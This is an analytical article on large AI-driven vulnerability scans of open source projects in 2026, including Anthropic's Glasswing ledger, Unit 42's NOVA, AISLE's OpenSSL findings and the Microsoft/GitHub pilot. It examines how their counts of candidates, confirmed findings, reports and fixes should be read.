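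A ban on AI-written reports would do much more harm. It would have excluded all three vulnerabilities pending in December 2025 and, by Stenberg's account, every report from the following autumn, presumably including the high-severity one. He also argues that ignoring a real flaw because of how someone found it leaves users exposed, and some of curl's developers have contracts to supply secure releases.

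QEMU has not banned AI either. It asks people to disclose when they have used AI, shorten the text, look for bugs in parts of the program that they use themselves, and propose a fix. Its developers are experimenting with language models that sort incoming reports and pass them to the right person. They have also argued about how much effort to put into doubtful reports, since some could describe real flaws.

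In June QEMU moved its security reports from an email address that one volunteer handled to its ordinary bug tracker, where they are kept confidential, so that more people could help with triage. About two-thirds of the code has maintainers who can review changes and deal with bugs. Nearly half of the open confidential reports concern the undermaintained parts. The project has triaged these reports, but Bennée doubts that anyone will look at them.

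## Large AI scans of open source software in 2026

Some of the reports curl received in 2026 came from companies that scan many projects. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub ran a pilot on six projects and published the results in November. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, announced in August that it had found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 projects. AISLE, which later sent curl the 160 ordinary bugs, found the twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed in its January release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May as part of its Project Glasswing.

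| Effort | Raw findings | Survived checking | Who checked | Accepted by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and Microsoft | thousands | 99 | the two companies' researchers | at least 55 | 55 |
| Unit 42 | – | 14,090 | its own system, then a final human review | – | – |
| AISLE on OpenSSL | – | at least 12 | OpenSSL's developers | 12 | 12 |
| Anthropic | 37,966 | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | six outside security firms | 3,635 answered | 629 |

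Anthropic counts the reports that maintainers answered, which is not the same as the number they agreed with.

### Checking before and after a report

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the GitHub and Microsoft pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, so at most about 5% of the findings became reports. The rest were not all false positives, because the process included merging duplicates.

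The pilot used MDASH, Microsoft's scanning system. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), one group of AI agents proposes flaws, a second group argues for and against each one, and a later stage merges duplicate findings. The rest of the pilot's figures come from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix to send with each report. They spent about two days on each project, which comes to roughly an hour per report sent if that means one person's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked throughout.

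An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports with suggested fixes made the work much faster. By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release. The same system also produced 59 bug reports for the Linux kernel, which led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVE numbers (Zhang 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*).

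Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* describes NOVA, a system in which AI agents read a project's code, pick out possible flaws and write a test to demonstrate each one. The system reruns the test in a clean environment, and other agents challenge the result. A person reviews the findings only at the final stage. At the 25 minutes per warning that Li and colleagues needed, reviewing all 14,090 findings would take about 5,900 hours, or 18 people working full time for the two months the scan lasted. Unit 42 does not give the size of its review team, so the final check may have been brief.

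Like a fuzzer's reproducer, the rerun is good evidence that something happens. But 92% of NOVA's findings were of kinds that fuzzers rarely look for, such as faulty access control. A test can show that one user can read another's file, but whether that is a flaw depends on what the developers intended. A crash is usually less open to dispute. The share of findings rated high or critical was 29% under one version of the standard severity scoring system and 40% under the next.

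The findings were also spread very unevenly.

| Type of project | Projects | Findings | Findings per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |
| Java | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| Ruby, Python and others | 12 | 1,524 | 127 |
| C and C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 |

The first three rows cover just 43 projects but account for 43% of the total. Many are large applications, so a high count is plausible, but a hundred reports might also share a few underlying mistakes. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Unit 42 does not name the 17 PHP projects or publish results for individual projects, as The DropTimes' *Unit 42 Says AI System Found 14,090 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* notes.

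Unit 42 also reports 4,141 cases in which an application could reach a flaw in a package it depends on. These cases trace back to about 1,300 flaws, and NOVA had a working demonstration for 2,776 of the cases. It is unclear whether the 14,090 includes these cases. If it does, one fix in a package could resolve several findings.

Only 85 of the 14,090 findings matched a public record. Unit 42 describes the other 99.4% as previously unreported, but some may have been reported privately, which leaves no public record until the project announces the flaw. Most of the 85 became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them, so other people were already finding some of the same flaws.

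Unit 42 compared its models on 14 projects. The most productive model had 235 confirmed findings, including 185 that no other model had. The least productive had 139, including 93 that no other model had. Unit 42 concludes that a scan needs several models. This agrees with the evidence that one pass of a model misses many real flaws, but the small overlap is also a reason for caution, because a false finding that passed the checks would probably appear in only one model's list too. Maintainers' verdicts would help to separate the two explanations, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many reports were sent, accepted or fixed. It says it is working with maintainers and with clearinghouses that pass on reports.

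The main evidence for the twelve flaws AISLE found in OpenSSL is the maintainers' judgment of them. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE's account. The company reported the flaws privately in the autumn and winter of 2025, and OpenSSL announced and fixed all twelve on 27 January 2026, using AISLE's own patches for five. OpenSSL rated one flaw high severity, while NIST rated it critical, at 9.8 out of 10. Three flaws dated from between 1998 and 2000, although Google and others had fuzzed and audited the code for years.

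AISLE also says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received CVE numbers dated 2025. This is impressive, since OpenSSL is among the most heavily tested open source projects. But the count doesn't measure recall or the false discovery rate, and calculating the latter would require knowing how many of AISLE's reports OpenSSL rejected.

### Who did the counting

Most of the totals come from the companies that built the systems. Microsoft counted its raw findings, Unit 42 its confirmed vulnerabilities and Anthropic its candidates, and each company has a product to promote. Palo Alto Networks, for example, sells a service that blocks attacks on flaws that have no patch yet, and its Unit 42 report recommends that service. A large number of unpatched flaws makes the service look more necessary.

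OpenSSL's developers judged for themselves which of the bugs AISLE reported were real, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The claim that AISLE found those bugs first comes from AISLE itself.

Microsoft and Anthropic published counts of the fixed bugs that their own systems had found, but the maintainers made the fixes, and outsiders can eventually look for the changes in public code. This makes fix counts the most reliable figures from the large scans, though also the slowest to arrive.

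### Anthropic's ledger

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models. Some of them use the models to search their own products for flaws, and Anthropic uses them to scan open source software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws in total. This presumably includes flaws in the partners' own products, since Anthropic's figures for open source are much lower. Outsiders can measure only the open source part, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

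Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with one entry per finding. Each entry starts as a *hash*, a code computed from the finding's details. The project and the kind of bug stay secret until Anthropic publishes those details. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the details have not changed. The figures below are for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
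|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 | 0.6% |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. The 37,966 candidates are therefore equivalent to a static analyser's list of warnings. Some coverage has mistakenly called them vulnerabilities, although they are counted before any checks.

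Reports reach maintainers in two ways, so the stages are not strictly nested. Anthropic passes some candidates to the outside firms, which reproduce the problem, assess it and write a report. Maintainers had received 1,862 findings this way. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that these "may contain false positives".

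Anthropic's best-known figure is its *true positive rate* of 94.2%, or 6,009 of the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed. This implies a false discovery rate of 5.8%, far below Coverity's 20% target. But the firms reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and these were not a random sample because Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. The firms had not reviewed nearly two-thirds of the reports that maintainers received.

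The rate also counts a finding as true if it repeats a known bug or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because it lies outside what the project tries to protect against. Anthropic's reason is that the firms give their verdicts before any maintainer has seen the report. It warns that a firm may misjudge a finding, and says patches are a more reliable measure but come later.

Anthropic attributes the small share of candidates it has reported to a shortage of people. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026), it wrote that it had over 29,000 candidates, had reviewed about 6,000 by hand, and had confirmed many bugs it had not yet had time to report. In response, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service modelled partly on OSS-Fuzz, in which maintainers ask for a scan and judge the findings themselves. This lets Anthropic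 send more reports, but it shifts the checking to maintainers, who have the least time for it.

### VulnCheck's review

The company VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, has reviewed these figures several times. The latest review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), appeared on 9 November. By its count, reported by Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, the ledger's 7,349 entries consisted of:

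- 217 marked as fixed;
- 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed;
- 193 not yet reported;
- 1,654 duplicates;
- 419 withdrawn.

Patrick Garrity, who wrote the review, accepts that AI is useful for finding vulnerabilities but argues that the results do not match Anthropic's launch announcement. Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

VulnCheck reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November. That is correct for ledger entries marked "fixed", but Anthropic's dashboard shows more patches. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patched findings on the dashboard in September. By November there were 629, a rise of 208, so fixes were slow but had not stopped. KIberblick explains that the dashboard counts every finding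 for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The ledger's "fixed" label seems to lag behind, perhaps because Anthropic keeps many entries secret until their disclosure period ends.

VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2% because so many entries are duplicates or withdrawn, and it is partly right. Of the 7,349 entries, 23% are duplicates, so there are considerably fewer distinct bugs than findings, as with AFL's unique crashes. VulnCheck's own figure of 4.4% understates the problem because it is a share of all the candidates, most of which have no ledger entry yet.

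But a duplicate is not a false report. In Anthropic's ledger, the label means that a finding matches another of Anthropic's own, although VulnCheck attributes the growth in duplicates to other people finding the same bugs while Anthropic waits. A withdrawn entry may be a mistake, a repeat of a known issue, or a finding that Anthropic re-entered with edited details.

The duplicates took up maintainers' time. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports directly to maintainers, but in November it gave the figure as 3,225. It explained that it no longer counted the many reported findings that had turned out to be duplicates. If most of the 1,654 duplicates were among the direct reports, about one in three of those counted in October repeated another Anthropic report.

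Others sometimes find the same bugs before Anthropic does. Garrity identified 18 findings whose patches were older than Anthropic's reports, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it.

In Garrity's September count of findings rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The real gap may be wider, since maintainers who reject a report usually publish no rating. In November, curl's maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanner and judged most of them to be ordinary bugs. This does not contradict Anthropic's 94.2% rate, because the outside firms do not check the scanner's reports, but it does show that the rate cannot be used to measure how projects judge the unchecked reports they receive.

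### Why the totals differ

A finding becomes a fix in several stages, and different people control each one.

The number of vulnerabilities "found" depends on the system and on what its maker counts. Anthropic's total includes unchecked suspicions, while Unit 42's includes only findings that passed its own tests. Unit 42 compares its total of 14,090 with the 10,000 vulnerabilities that Google's OSS-Fuzz had reached by August 2023, but Google was counting flaws that OSS-Fuzz had helped to "identify and fix".

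The number of reported findings depends on how many Anthropic can check and send to maintainers. This number is easy to misread because security researchers often use "disclosed" to mean "made public". A contributor to the security mailing list Openwall (2026) pointed out in May that "disclosed" on Anthropic's dashboard means "reported to maintainers". VulnCheck describes all 7,349 ledger entries as public, though many show little more than a hash, a status and a rating.

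*Accepted* depends on where each project draws the line between a bug and a vulnerability. An acknowledgement may mean only that someone replied.

Whether a finding gets a CVE number depends on who assigns the numbers and whether anyone asks for one. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so a real vulnerability may have no number. GitHub also issues its own identifiers, and one finding can have both kinds. Anthropic counts 230 CVE records for findings in its ledger. VulnCheck counts 442 for Anthropic because it also searches public records and Linux kernel changes for flaws credited to the company. Neither count is wrong. The 442 are about 0.5% of the CVE numbers published in 2026, and VulnCheck uses this small share as evidence that Glasswing has underdelivered. The share is weak evidence about quality, because the other CVE numbers come from everyone else who looks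 for flaws in any software. Attackers have used only two of the 442, but that is also weak evidence, because the aim of finding flaws early is to fix them before anyone exploits them.

Whether a bug gets fixed depends on the maintainers' time. A bug counted as fixed may be fixed in the project's code but not in a release, as with 41 of the 55 fixes in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot. Users are protected only once they install the fix.

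### What a low number of fixes means

Maintainers had patched 629 of Glasswing's 37,966 candidates, or 1.7%. This low share does not by itself imply a high error rate, because maintainers did not know about some 87% of the candidates. They had patched 12% of the 5,087 they did know about.

Even that figure mixes old reports with new ones. Anthropic's ledger listed about 2,300 reported findings in early September and nearly 5,100 by November, so more than half had been listed for less than two months. As of May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported, or 6%. The patched share has since doubled, even though the number of reports has tripled.

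Maintainers also leave many true reports unaddressed, as Debian's maintainers did with most of the crashes that Mayhem found. In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, a Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time.

Other scans differ widely in the share of reports that led to a fix.

| Scan | Reports | Fixed | Share |
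|---|---|---|---|
| KIberblick's own service, 15 projects | 120 | about 96 | 80% |
| Microsoft on Linux | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| GitHub and Microsoft, six projects | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Trail of Bits, 70 projects | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Anthropic, 680 projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The companies that sent fewer reports got a larger share fixed. KIberblick attributes its own result to checking every finding before reporting it, and the pilot's researchers did the same. This probably explains part of the difference, but the companies also chose different projects and had been sending reports for different lengths of time. GitHub, for instance, picked projects it already helped to fund. Another 213 of the bugs Trail of Bits reported had a fix waiting for approval. The number of reports per project does not explain the difference, because Anthropic sent an average of only seven or eight to each.

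The share of reports fixed could therefore be low even if nearly all the reports were true, or because many were false. The fixes suggest that at least roughly 12% of Anthropic's reports described something maintainers thought worth changing, though not necessarily a vulnerability. Estimating the false discovery rate would require a count of the reports that maintainers examined and rejected, with their reasons, which neither Anthropic's dashboard nor Unit 42's report includes.
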